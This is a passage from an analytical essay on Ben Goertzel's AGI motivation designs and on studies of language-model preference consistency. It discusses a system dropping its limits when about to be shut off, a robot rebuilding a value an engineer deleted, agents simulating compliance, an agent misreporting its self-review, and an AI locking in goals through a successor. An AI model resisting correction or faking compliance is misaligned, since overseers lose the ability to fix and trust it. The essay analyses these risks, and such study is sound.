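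He did identify a possible benefit of this method. A system that has to predict the results of its own modifications has a reason to stay simple enough to understand itself. The more gradual method gives a weaker reason, because the system only has to find its next stabilizing step.

Goertzel expected real systems to combine these metagoals. A system might let its goals evolve slowly when it could do so reliably, and otherwise keep them stable. If it did very badly at its goals for a long time, it could allow faster change. If neither approach seemed compatible with its survival or growth, it could set both aside and modify itself more adventurously. This last exception could be dangerous, because a system that people were about to turn off would be free to drop its limits when they most needed it to keep them.

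### MetaMo and its two overgoals

Lian and Goertzel described a motivational framework called MetaMo in a paper for the 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence. In MetaMo, two "overgoals" influence how the system pursues its ordinary goals. Individuation favors keeping a coherent identity, respecting safety limits and avoiding disruptive change. Transcendence favors exploration, growth and revision. Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) explain in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* that a system with only individuation would become rigid, and one with only transcendence would become reckless.

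The overgoals come from David Weinbaum (Weaver)'s theory of open-ended intelligence, in which an intelligent system maintains itself and also grows beyond its present form. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel argues that such a system can use expected reward as a tool, refining its definitions of actions and rewards to suit the situation, but shouldn't have reward maximization built in as its highest purpose. He also writes that it is generally impossible or infeasible to predict which goals the system will appear to pursue after it transcends itself. Pursuing transcendence therefore encourages changes that make a system's goals hard to preserve.

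MetaMo's stability condition is meant to keep this tension under control:

$$d\big(F(x),F(y)\big) \le c \cdot d(x,y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c < 1$$

This is the contraction condition again, with an allowance $\varepsilon$ for imperfect correction. Here $x$ and $y$ are two possible motivational states, including goals and settings such as arousal. $F$ is one cycle in which the system works out what a situation means for its goals and then decides what to do. If $c$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, two versions of an agent that start 1 apart will end up no more than about 0.25 apart. A slightly different remark from a user therefore can't put the agent in a completely different motivational state a few cycles later.

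The condition limits how sensitive the agent is to disturbances, but it applies equally to an agent with bad goals. If it holds for every possible state, the agent's starting goals also have little effect on where it ends up. Mikeda and Goertzel write that individuation tightens the condition near safety boundaries, so the outcome depends on whether the designers put those boundaries in the right places.

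Some MetaMo code is public. Hyperon's short forum notice, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, links to it and presents the framework as a way to achieve stability, adaptability and ethical alignment, but reports no tests of these properties.

### An agent that can have enough

Mikeda and Goertzel's June 2026 design combines MetaMo with OpenPsi, which gives a system's top-level goals more currency when a measured need leaves its target range. It is for agents that mostly talk, so the agents' needs are social and intellectual, such as being competent, reducing uncertainty, caring for the user and staying within legitimate bounds.

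The agent tries to keep each need within a target band rather than maximize it. For example, if a user arrives in distress, the agent's need to provide care becomes urgent, and it might offer sympathy followed by a breathing exercise. Once the user is calm, the need is back within its band and the agent can stop. A system that maximized care would always have a reason to offer more. Mikeda and Goertzel compare such a system to a "pathological caretaker". In their design, the agent can choose to stay silent.

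Target bands remove one reason for extreme behavior, but others remain. An agent could keep its need for companionship satisfied by making a user dependent on it. It might also work very hard to make sure a need never leaves its band, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker might keep checking its count.

To choose an action, the agent gives each option a score:

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \left(\prod_j C_{ij}(a)\right)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \big(1 - D_{ik}(a)\big)$$

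For each goal $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, the $C$ terms are considerations in favor of the action, $p_i$ is the number of these considerations, and the $D$ terms are objections. The formula takes a geometric mean of the considerations, so a high value for one can't fully make up for a low value for another. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

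Mikeda and Goertzel write that a strong objection, especially about legitimacy or safety, works like a veto. But in the formula, an objection only reduces the score for its own goal. Suppose an agent could comfort a user with a lie, and care and legitimacy both have a weight of 1. The lie might score 0.9 for care and, because of a full-strength objection, 0 for legitimacy. An honest answer might score 0.3 for care and 0.5 for legitimacy. The lie's total would be 0.9 and the honest answer's 0.8, so the agent would choose the lie. To make the objection a veto, the designers would have to apply it to every goal or rule out the action before scoring.

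After each cycle, a "governor" limits how much the agent's motivational state can change:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,x_t + \alpha_t\,x_t^*$$

Here $x_t$ is the present state, $x_t^*$ is the proposed one, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the proposed change that the agent accepts. Individuation lowers this share and transcendence raises it. With $\alpha_t$ at 0.05, the agent makes only a twentieth of the change in each cycle. But if it received the same proposal every cycle, it would be more than halfway to the proposed state after 14 cycles and almost there after 100. The governor therefore slows a bad change enough to give people time to notice it, but doesn't prevent it.

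Mikeda and Goertzel do not present the design as a complete, implemented system, and they have not finished connecting the scoring formula to MetaMo's stability condition. They also warn that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. They respond by keeping detailed records of the agent's motives and actions for people to inspect.

### Goals that grow back

The metagoals of 2024 apply to changes that a system chooses. In *Goals That Grow Back*, from July 2026, Goertzel extends the idea to changes that merely happen to it, such as damage or forgetting. He distinguishes three ways of having a goal:

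- A stored goal is written down somewhere in the system.
- A stable goal is one that the system's deliberate self-modifications don't drift away from.
- A possessed goal is one that the system's ordinary thinking, memory and self-repair would rebuild if someone deleted it.

The test of whether a system possesses a goal is to delete the goal and see whether the system recovers it. If a language model has a goal only because of a sentence in its prompt, deleting the sentence removes the goal. But if someone could delete a person's explicit commitment to honesty, the person would still notice deceptions, remember the consequences of past lies, and find evasion uncomfortable. These habits and memories would probably lead the person to form a similar commitment again. To pass the test, the recovered goal must also influence behavior again, not just be restated.

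Goertzel believes Hyperon's OmegaClaw agents can have goals in this sense, because the goals they pursue spread through their long-term memory, which guides their actions. He thinks his agents based on OpenClaw, another agent system, are less capable of this because their memory influences their thinking less.

In a Hyperon system, each core value would have its own region of the knowledge network. The region would hold a statement of the value, the memories the system learned it from, the judgments that support it and the links through which it affects decisions. Repair rules would restore missing pieces. The system would use the memories to derive a lost statement again, and it would reconnect a statement that no longer influenced decisions.

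A measurement that Goertzel calls a "dial" would show how much of a value is missing or disconnected, with zero meaning that the value is fully in place. The system has the value only if its normal activity brings the dial back down and damage raises the dial only in proportion to how severe the damage is. Every repair step would also lower the dial, so the repairs must eventually finish. Engineers could check in advance whether repairing the same damage in a different order would produce a different value. If it would, the system never had one definite value.

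Suppose, as in the earlier arithmetic, that each round of repair leaves 80% of the dial's reading, and that each self-modification adds at most 0.05. With one round of repair between modifications, the reading just after each modification eventually stays at or below about 0.25. With five rounds, repair leaves only about 33%, so each modification could add nearly 0.17 without raising this limit. More time for repair therefore makes larger changes safe. Goertzel wants the checkpoint that approves self-modifications to compare the size of each change with the repair available, so it might allow a change when the system is healthy and refuse the same change when the system is still recovering from damage.

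Repair needs processing time, which it has to get through the attention economy. Suppose other work uses so much of this time that each round of repair removes only 2% of the reading. The ceiling then rises tenfold to 2.5, although the self-modifications are no larger. An attacker could therefore weaken a value without changing it directly, by using up the processing time that repair needs. Goertzel therefore wants the system to guarantee repair a minimum share of resources instead of making it compete for them. This guarantee would itself need protection from self-modification, so the design again depends on a part that is harder to change than the rest.

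### How would anyone measure it?

Goertzel proposes copying an agent into an isolated environment, damaging one of its values in various ways, and timing the recovery. The results would give the value's "regenerative depth", the amount and kind of damage it can recover from. Researchers could leave some kinds of damage out of the first tests and then check whether the measured depth predicts how the agent recovers from them.

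He developed the theory in conversation with Anthropic's Claude and a group of OmegaClaw agents, and put the theorems and proofs in a longer technical paper. When he published the essay, he said the experiments would be done soon and that testing one value in one agent would give the first measurement of the system's regenerative depth. His claim that OmegaClaw agents can have goals was therefore a judgment based on their design rather than on test results.

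The dial can only count damage that the system is able to look for, and an earlier incident suggests that this could be a serious limitation. Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab* describes an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick that reviewed seven of its beliefs about itself. The agent later reported that its review had found no inflated beliefs, but that some proved to be inflated when a colleague named Kevin challenged them. It said in one message that Kevin had exposed five, and in another that he had exposed two. It explained that its memory was divided into compartments, and that the contradictions became visible only when someone compared the compartments.

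Max suggested regular checks across compartments, whether or not the agent notices anything wrong. Goertzel agreed, and added a theorem to a paper on honesty showing that penalties can't make an agent avoid defects it can't detect. A few days later, Max said it had built parts of a system for these checks but wasn't yet running them continuously. Max is an agent reporting on itself, so its reports are weak evidence of how its memory works. But a dial for values would need the same kind of outside check, because a value could look intact in its own region while the system ignored it everywhere else.

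### What if the damage is a correction?

A commenter on Goertzel's essay raised a more basic objection. The dial measures how far the system has moved from its present goal, but not whether the move is damage or a justified revision. The checkpoint only compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair. A system that possesses a value deeply could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old value.

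Suppose a household robot has learned to protect people's health and has started pouring away its owner's wine. An engineer deletes the instruction behind this behavior, but the robot rebuilds it from memories of being praised for keeping people healthy. The robot passes the deletion test by restoring the instruction, which also means that the engineer's correction has failed. Greater regenerative depth would make the robot harder to corrupt but also harder to fix.

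No reply from Goertzel appears under the comment, but in his essay he asks whether persistence is the same as goodness "or just stubbornness", and writes that goals should be able to change through supervised, carefully considered self-modification. Part of his design could also help with such changes. When the system changes a structure that a value depends on, it has to supply a map from the old structure to the new one so that the repair rules still work. Engineers could extend this requirement to changes in the value itself. In the robot's case, they would revise the memories and repair rules along with the instruction, so that the robot would rebuild the corrected instruction.

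This would let an approved correction last, but someone or something still has to decide which corrections to approve. If the robot decides, it will use the values the engineer is trying to correct. If the engineer decides, the robot has to accept changes that conflict with its own values, and an attacker who gained the engineer's access could make a harmful change last just as long.

A second reader pointed out that repairing one value may damage another. For example, a robot might rebuild its concern for health by drawing on memories that also support its respect for people's choices, and interpret those memories differently afterwards. Each value's dial could go down during its own repair and up during the other's. The reader argued that a system with many values and limited resources might never get back to where it started.

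## Did the designs contradict the scepticism?

Goertzel doubted that explicit goals could fully drive a highly intelligent system, yet he kept designing systems with explicit goals. Whether he contradicted himself depends on which of three claims about a system is at issue:

- It contains explicit goals, meaning that some part of it represents what it is supposed to bring about.
- Its explicit goals drive everything it does.
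- Its choices maximize one fixed utility function.

A system can satisfy one of these without the others. A household robot might have a written goal of keeping the house clean but spend most of the day on unrelated habits. Another might act only to serve its goals but weigh them differently in the morning and the evening. A toy that always rolls toward the brighter of two lights acts as if it were maximizing brightness, although no part of it represents that goal.

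Goertzel never denied that a system can contain explicit goals. In his March 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, he expressed only cautious doubt about the second claim, writing that a highly intelligent system of that kind "may not be possible" to build. In the second part of the dialogue, in April, he added that he wasn't confident a superhuman AGI's activity would be "usefully describable as optimizing anything". This is weaker than denying that a utility function exists, because a description can be correct and still be useless. Both remarks were about highly intelligent systems, and OpenCog was not one.

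### What does it take to have a utility function?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a chooser's preferences fit a utility function. The preferences are among prospects, which can be certain outcomes or gambles. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used the four conditions to test language models. In plain words, they are:

- **Completeness:** Given any two prospects, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
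- **Transitivity:** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when each is only one possible result of a gamble and the rest of the gamble is the same.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the prospect with the highest expected number. It doesn't have to contain those numbers or calculate anything.

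OpenCog's documented rule for choosing actions can fail this test even if nothing inside the system changes. The system first picks a promising, feasible goal, then the best procedure for achieving it. The designers gave no formula for the first step, so suppose the system multiplies each goal's currency by the best available chance of achieving it and picks the goal with the highest product.

A virtual dog might have 60 units for pleasing its owner and 50 for finding novelty. Staying in the garden is certain to please the owner but provides no novelty. Going to the park is certain to provide novelty but won't please the owner. The owner goal scores 60 and the novelty goal 50, so the dog stays in the garden.

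Now the dog has to choose between the park and a coin toss that sends it to either the garden or the park. It prefers the garden to the park, so independence requires it to prefer the toss, which at worst leads to the park. But the toss has only a 0.5 chance of pleasing the owner, so the owner goal now scores 30. The novelty goal still scores 50, because the park is certain to achieve it. The dog therefore picks the novelty goal and goes straight to the park.

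No utility function can produce this pair of choices. A weighted sum avoids the problem because it counts both goals at once. It gives the toss 30 + 25 = 55, between the park's 50 and the garden's 60.

### The dog changes its mind

Suppose the system does use a weighted sum. In the earlier fetching example, the dog had 60 units for pleasing its owner, 30 for novelty and 10 for saving energy. Fetching scored 51, exploring 33 and resting 9, so it fetched. Now suppose the same 100 units are split 20, 60 and 20, and everything outside the dog stays the same.

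| Action | Please owner (20) | Find novelty (60) | Save energy (20) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0 × 20 = 0 | 22 |
| Explore | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0 × 20 = 0 | 56 |
| Rest | 0 × 20 = 0 | 0 × 60 = 0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 18 |

The dog now explores, although each action still leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

No fixed utility function over outer outcomes fits both choices. Let $U(o)$ be the value of an outcome $o$, such as "owner pleased, nothing new found". The first choice requires

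$$\sum_o p(o \mid \text{fetch})\,U(o) > \sum_o p(o \mid \text{explore})\,U(o)$$

and the second requires the opposite. Neither the probabilities nor $U$ has changed, so both sides are the same numbers as before, and the inequality can't hold in both directions. If the two sides were equal, the dog could go either way, but scores of 51 against 33 and then 22 against 56 are not indifference.

A utility function that includes the dog's inner state does fit:

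$$U(o, w) = \sum_g w_g\, a_g(o)$$

Here $w_g$ is the currency that goal $g$ has at the time, and $a_g(o)$ is 1 if outcome $o$ achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't. The function stays the same when $w_g$ changes.

Decision theory allows preferences to depend on a state. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), a paper on training language models from human feedback, applies a standard theorem about such preferences. If they meet the four conditions, a separate set of utilities for each state can represent them, and the total value is the sum over the states. In the paper, the states are prompts and the outcomes are a model's responses. For the dog, the states would be its possible allocations of currency.

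However, the theorem applies to preferences among whole policies, which specify what to do in every state, and the dog has no such preferences. It compares actions using the currency its goals have now, and never considers whether a policy of fetching in one state and exploring in another would be better.

The fit with inner states may also be weak evidence about the system, because any behavior fits if the state includes enough inner detail. Suppose a dog chooses its actions with a random-number generator. An observer can include the generator's reading in the state, assign 1 to whatever the dog does at that reading, and assign 0 to everything else. These assignments fit the dog's behavior perfectly without predicting any of it.

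OpenCog's case is better than this, because engineers can read the goals' currency before the system acts. If the energy goal keeps its 10 units and the owner goal gradually loses currency to the novelty goal, the formula predicts that the dog will switch from fetching to exploring when the owner goal falls below 48 units. An experiment could check this prediction. But to predict the dog's behaviour over a week, engineers would also need to know how currency will move between its goals, which the utility function doesn't describe.

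The fit also holds only from moment to moment. If the dog were maximizing $U(o, w)$ over time, it would try to change how its currency is allocated. With all 100 units on saving energy, it could score 90 by lying down, far more than it gets from fetching or exploring now. OpenCog's designers leave the allocation to the bank and the measured needs, so the system isn't supposed to adjust it to raise its score.

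### Which design satisfies which claim?

The answers differ from design to design:

| Design | Contains explicit goals? | Do they drive everything? | One fixed utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novamente | Yes | No | No |
| OpenCog | Yes | No | Only if it uses a weighted sum and the function includes its currency |
| Fixed GOLEM | Yes | They determine which program runs | Roughly, in choosing programs |
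| Goal-stability metagoals | Yes | No | Possibly, once the goals settle |
| Moderated goal evolution | Yes | No | No |

Novamente came close to contradicting the scepticism in one respect. Its Satisfaction node added up the factors its programmers considered desirable, and a fixed formula of this kind could serve as a utility function. But other goals could also become active, and no built-in hierarchy put Satisfaction first, so the system's choices didn't have to maximize the formula.

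The fixed version of GOLEM is the closest of Goertzel's designs to a maximizer, because its GoalEvaluator never changes. But it can only pick from the programs it has found, and its estimates change whenever it gets a new Predictor.

GOLEM could also install OpenCog, including the activity that isn't started by any goal. If unstructured play makes good futures more likely, GOLEM would select a program that plays. Each bout of play would then serve the goal only indirectly, as coffee breaks serve a company's profits.

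The metagoal designs also leave room for activity without a goal. In 2024, Goertzel described the PRIMUS architecture as driven partly by top-level goals and partly by "other factors including spontaneous self-organization". He saw any such architecture as only a starting point for a system that may revise its goals and perhaps rebuild its hardware. Under goal stability, the goals might eventually become almost fixed, though their relative urgency could still vary. Under moderated goal evolution, he wanted something like "reflective strange attractors". A strange attractor is a pattern of motion that stays within bounds but never settles or exactly repeats, so a system whose goals evolved this way would have no final utility function.

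Goertzel's 2026 work on goals that regrow after damage doesn't require fixed goals either. He gives the example of himself at 18, when he expected never to have children because they would distract him from research. He now has five children and a grandchild.

### The case for a contradiction

Goertzel expressed his doubt on March 10, 2012, in a dialogue with Muehlhauser. The next day, in the same dialogue, he wrote that the mind he and others proposed to build would have a "non-human-like propensity to choose its actions rationally based on its goals". He was therefore reassuring critics partly by saying that this mind would follow its goals more closely than people follow theirs.

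A month earlier, in the paper that proposed teaching ethics to OpenCog, Goertzel and Pitt had advised developers to give AGI systems stable, hierarchical goals. They thought "goal" was only a useful rule of thumb for describing people, who drop goals, pursue conflicting ones and often seem to have none. They wanted machines to have more precise goals. When those goals conflicted, the system should "optimize a balance between them" and avoid swinging from one to the other. It would need a rule for how much of one goal to give up for more of another, and a complete and permanent set of such rules would come close to a utility function.

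Goertzel and Pitt also suggested that the system could check its spontaneous actions for predicted harm to its goals. If every spontaneous action had to pass this check, the goals would constrain everything the system did, even if they did not drive all of it.

Goertzel described GOLEM to Muehlhauser as a concrete design for a potentially Friendly AI, and thought it was greater progress toward one than anything the Singularity Institute had published. That is an awkward claim to make for a machine with a fixed goal, because he also argued that real minds probably can't work that way.

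A critic could therefore accuse Goertzel of changing how much goals matter to suit the argument. He treated goals as firm enough to offer reassurance that OpenCog would be kind, but as loose enough to drift when he considered whether a superintelligence would fill the universe with Mickey Mouses.

### The case against

Goertzel and Pitt wanted explicit goals to play a "central (though not necessarily dominating) role". They thought goals should govern a significant percentage of the system's activity, but that this "need not be 100 per cent", and gave OpenCog's spontaneous activity as an example. They also warned that a system with explicit goals might not actually pursue them, because other processes could intervene. They published this a month before Goertzel expressed his doubts to Muehlhauser, so he didn't invent the qualification afterwards to reconcile those doubts with his designs.

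He treated goals similarly in 2015, when he described the supplied goals as seeds. In the IEET article, he wrote that top-level goals were meant to point an OpenCog system's self-organizing activity in a general direction, not to control the system as precisely as a temperature setting controls a thermostat. The system might even reinterpret its top-level goals as a result of learning that served no particular goal.

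The article predicts that OpenCog would be more logically consistent than people. Goertzel based this on the system's use of probability, which would make it less prone to wishful thinking. This would mainly make its beliefs consistent, which is not enough to give it a utility function. The dog in the fetching example has perfectly consistent beliefs about what each action will achieve, and it still reverses its choice when its currency moves.

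GOLEM also falls outside Goertzel's main doubt, which was about the resources needed to pursue explicit goals. He offered GOLEM as a design for unlimited computing power, and it might never be feasible to build. Even assuming such power, he claims only that GOLEM "may be capable" of preserving its initial goals, in the 2014 abstract.

The designs therefore don't contradict Goertzel's doubts as he stated them. The critic's charge about kindness and Mickey Mouses is harder to answer, because Goertzel needs a reason why good goals would last longer than silly ones. One possible reason comes from his 2002 draft, in which friendly company reinforces the system's idea of Friendliness. Presumably nobody would reinforce an obsession with Mickey Mouse. This position is consistent, but it makes the stability of good goals depend on the system's surroundings, so it gives little reassurance about a system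 that has stopped paying attention to people.

### Would a drifting system build one that doesn't drift?

A system without a fixed utility function might still build a successor that has one. A commenter on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued that an AI's goals, even if changeable at first, would become fixed once it understood its own workings. The reasoning is that a system with vague, drifting goals would eventually learn how to build a successor with precise, fixed ones. It would then build that successor because the successor would pursue the system's present goals more reliably.

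The virtual dog shows why this might be tempting. Suppose its goals have 60, 30 and 10 units now, and it expects them to have 20, 60 and 20 half the time. It will then fetch half the time and explore the other half. By its present weights, fetching is worth 51 and exploring 33, for an average of 42. A successor that kept the present weights would always fetch and score 51, so the dog has a reason to build it.

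But the same dog would build a different successor at another time. With 20, 60 and 20 units, it would value a successor that always explores at 56 and its own mixed behavior at 39. The goals it made permanent would depend on which needs happened to be urgent when it worked out how to do so.

This result comes from treating urgency as value. In OpenPsi, a goal's currency rises and falls with a measured need. A dog that understood this would know that its wish to please its owner will fade after a few rounds of fetch, much as a hungry person knows that dinner will end the hunger. The dog would have no reason to build a dog that fetches forever. It might build one with a fixed utility function that takes its needs into account, but this successor would change its choices as its needs changed, just as the original does.

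Making goals precise can also damage them. If a system's goal is to help people flourish, but it can't yet define flourishing, a successor with a fixed definition might serve the goal worse than a system that keeps learning. Goertzel and Pitt recommended that a system's top-level goals include a better understanding of its other top-level goals. A system with this goal would undermine it by making its current interpretation of the others permanent. The same is true of a system that has growth as a goal in itself.

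The argument also assumes that explicit goals control the decision to build a successor, which Goertzel doubted. The best answer to him is that explicit goals might need to control that decision only once, because a successor with fixed goals might never go back to drifting. If the chance of building such a successor were 1% a year, it would be about 63% over a century. For drift to last, something would have to keep the yearly chance extremely low.

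The project may be too difficult, because the system would have to solve the problem that GOLEM was supposed to solve, with limited computing power. Or its designers may not build it for radical self-modification. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that an AI could probably be well above human intelligence without being designed for that. Muehlhauser thought advanced AIs would want to improve themselves anyway, because this would help them achieve their final goals.

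Pressure could also come from outside. A trader who learned how to trigger the dog's changes of priority could charge it to swap a ball for a walk, then charge it to swap back, and repeat this until it had nothing left. The risk of being exploited this way, which economists call a money pump, gives a system a reason to protect its priorities from manipulation. It doesn't give the system a reason to stop them from changing, since people who pay for dinner in the evening and a bed at night aren't being cheated.

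### Do language models' choices fit one utility function?

Researchers have begun to test large language models in ways that could separate the three claims. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 possible outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. Larger models' choices fitted a utility function better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

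*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes the agreement as surviving many superficial changes, such as translating the questions into seven languages or altering the capitalization and labels. But the paper is about how a model's deployment context changes its preferences, which is closer to what happens when OpenCog's currency moves.

Part of the apparent consistency may also come from averaging. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, a common way to cancel out a preference for whichever option comes first. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, show what pooling can hide. They gave five models pairs of stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, and asked which violation was worse. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in both orders produced 60 sets of choices.

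A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed it at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 of them. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or its violations in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all the sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear moral ranking, but it matched none of their individual sets.

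Even so, 36 out of 60 is far better than chance. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set of choices in 400 would fit a ranking. The models' choices are structured, but the structure depends on how the researchers ask the questions.

The same kind of averaging would mislead someone watching the virtual dog. If the dog spends equal time in its two states, its currency averages 40, 45 and 15 units. Exploring then scores 44.5, fetching 36.5 and resting 13.5, so the dog seems to prefer exploring, although it actually fetches half the time.

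Models seem more consistent when the options come with clear numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose among investments with stated returns and risks. The models were perfect or nearly perfect on transitivity and continuity. The order of a model's preferences was fairly stable, but moving an option to another place in the list could change how much the model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two.

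Judging someone else's preferences seems to be a different task. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions such as how much a person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They found large, persistent inconsistencies and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the answers. A system designed like OpenCog would need to make many such judgments to pursue a goal such as human fulfillment.

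Tak and colleagues found that models met the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions more often when they reasoned before answering. Wasson's team measured immediate answers, as did Buchanan and Foster, so both groups may have underestimated how consistent models can be.

Tak's team also induced emotions in a model, through the prompt or by altering its internal activity, to test whether emotion makes choices inconsistent or only replaces one consistent set of preferences with another. They found some of each. Consistency fell modestly, and a prompt that induced fear made the model refuse almost every gamble. A model with a stable utility function in each mood would resemble the dog with a weighted sum, whose choices make sense to an observer who knows how it weighs its options.

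*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some of the three claims can be true without the others. For each of seven models, Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the model's choices among outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

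If the rankings motivated the models, the first group of texts should have been better. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred them only 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. The models could adjust the quality of their work, since judges preferred the texts written with direct encouragement 76.8% of the time, and a harmful cause made the work worse. So a utility function fitted the models' stated choices very well without driving what they did in another task.

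In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that more intelligent systems might be harder to describe with a single goal, which is closer to Goertzel's doubt. They measured how much of a model's error was consistent and how much varied from one attempt to the next. The varying share grew as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones.

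This gives Goertzel limited support. The varying share of a model's error can grow while its total error shrinks. If the total falls from 10 to 2 and the varying part from 4 to 1.5, the varying share rises from 40% to 75%, although the model has become more predictable overall. The researchers also compared answers with a target they had set, so they did not test whether the models had a utility function of their own. The commercial models they used, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025 and are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

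None of these studies tested Novamente, OpenCog or GOLEM. The language models they tested had no explicit goal atoms competing for currency, and they weren't rewriting themselves between questions. The results are more relevant to Hyperon's OmegaClaw agents, which combine language models with a knowledge network. Such an agent could store a stable goal in its network and still choose differently because the options were presented to its language model in a different order.
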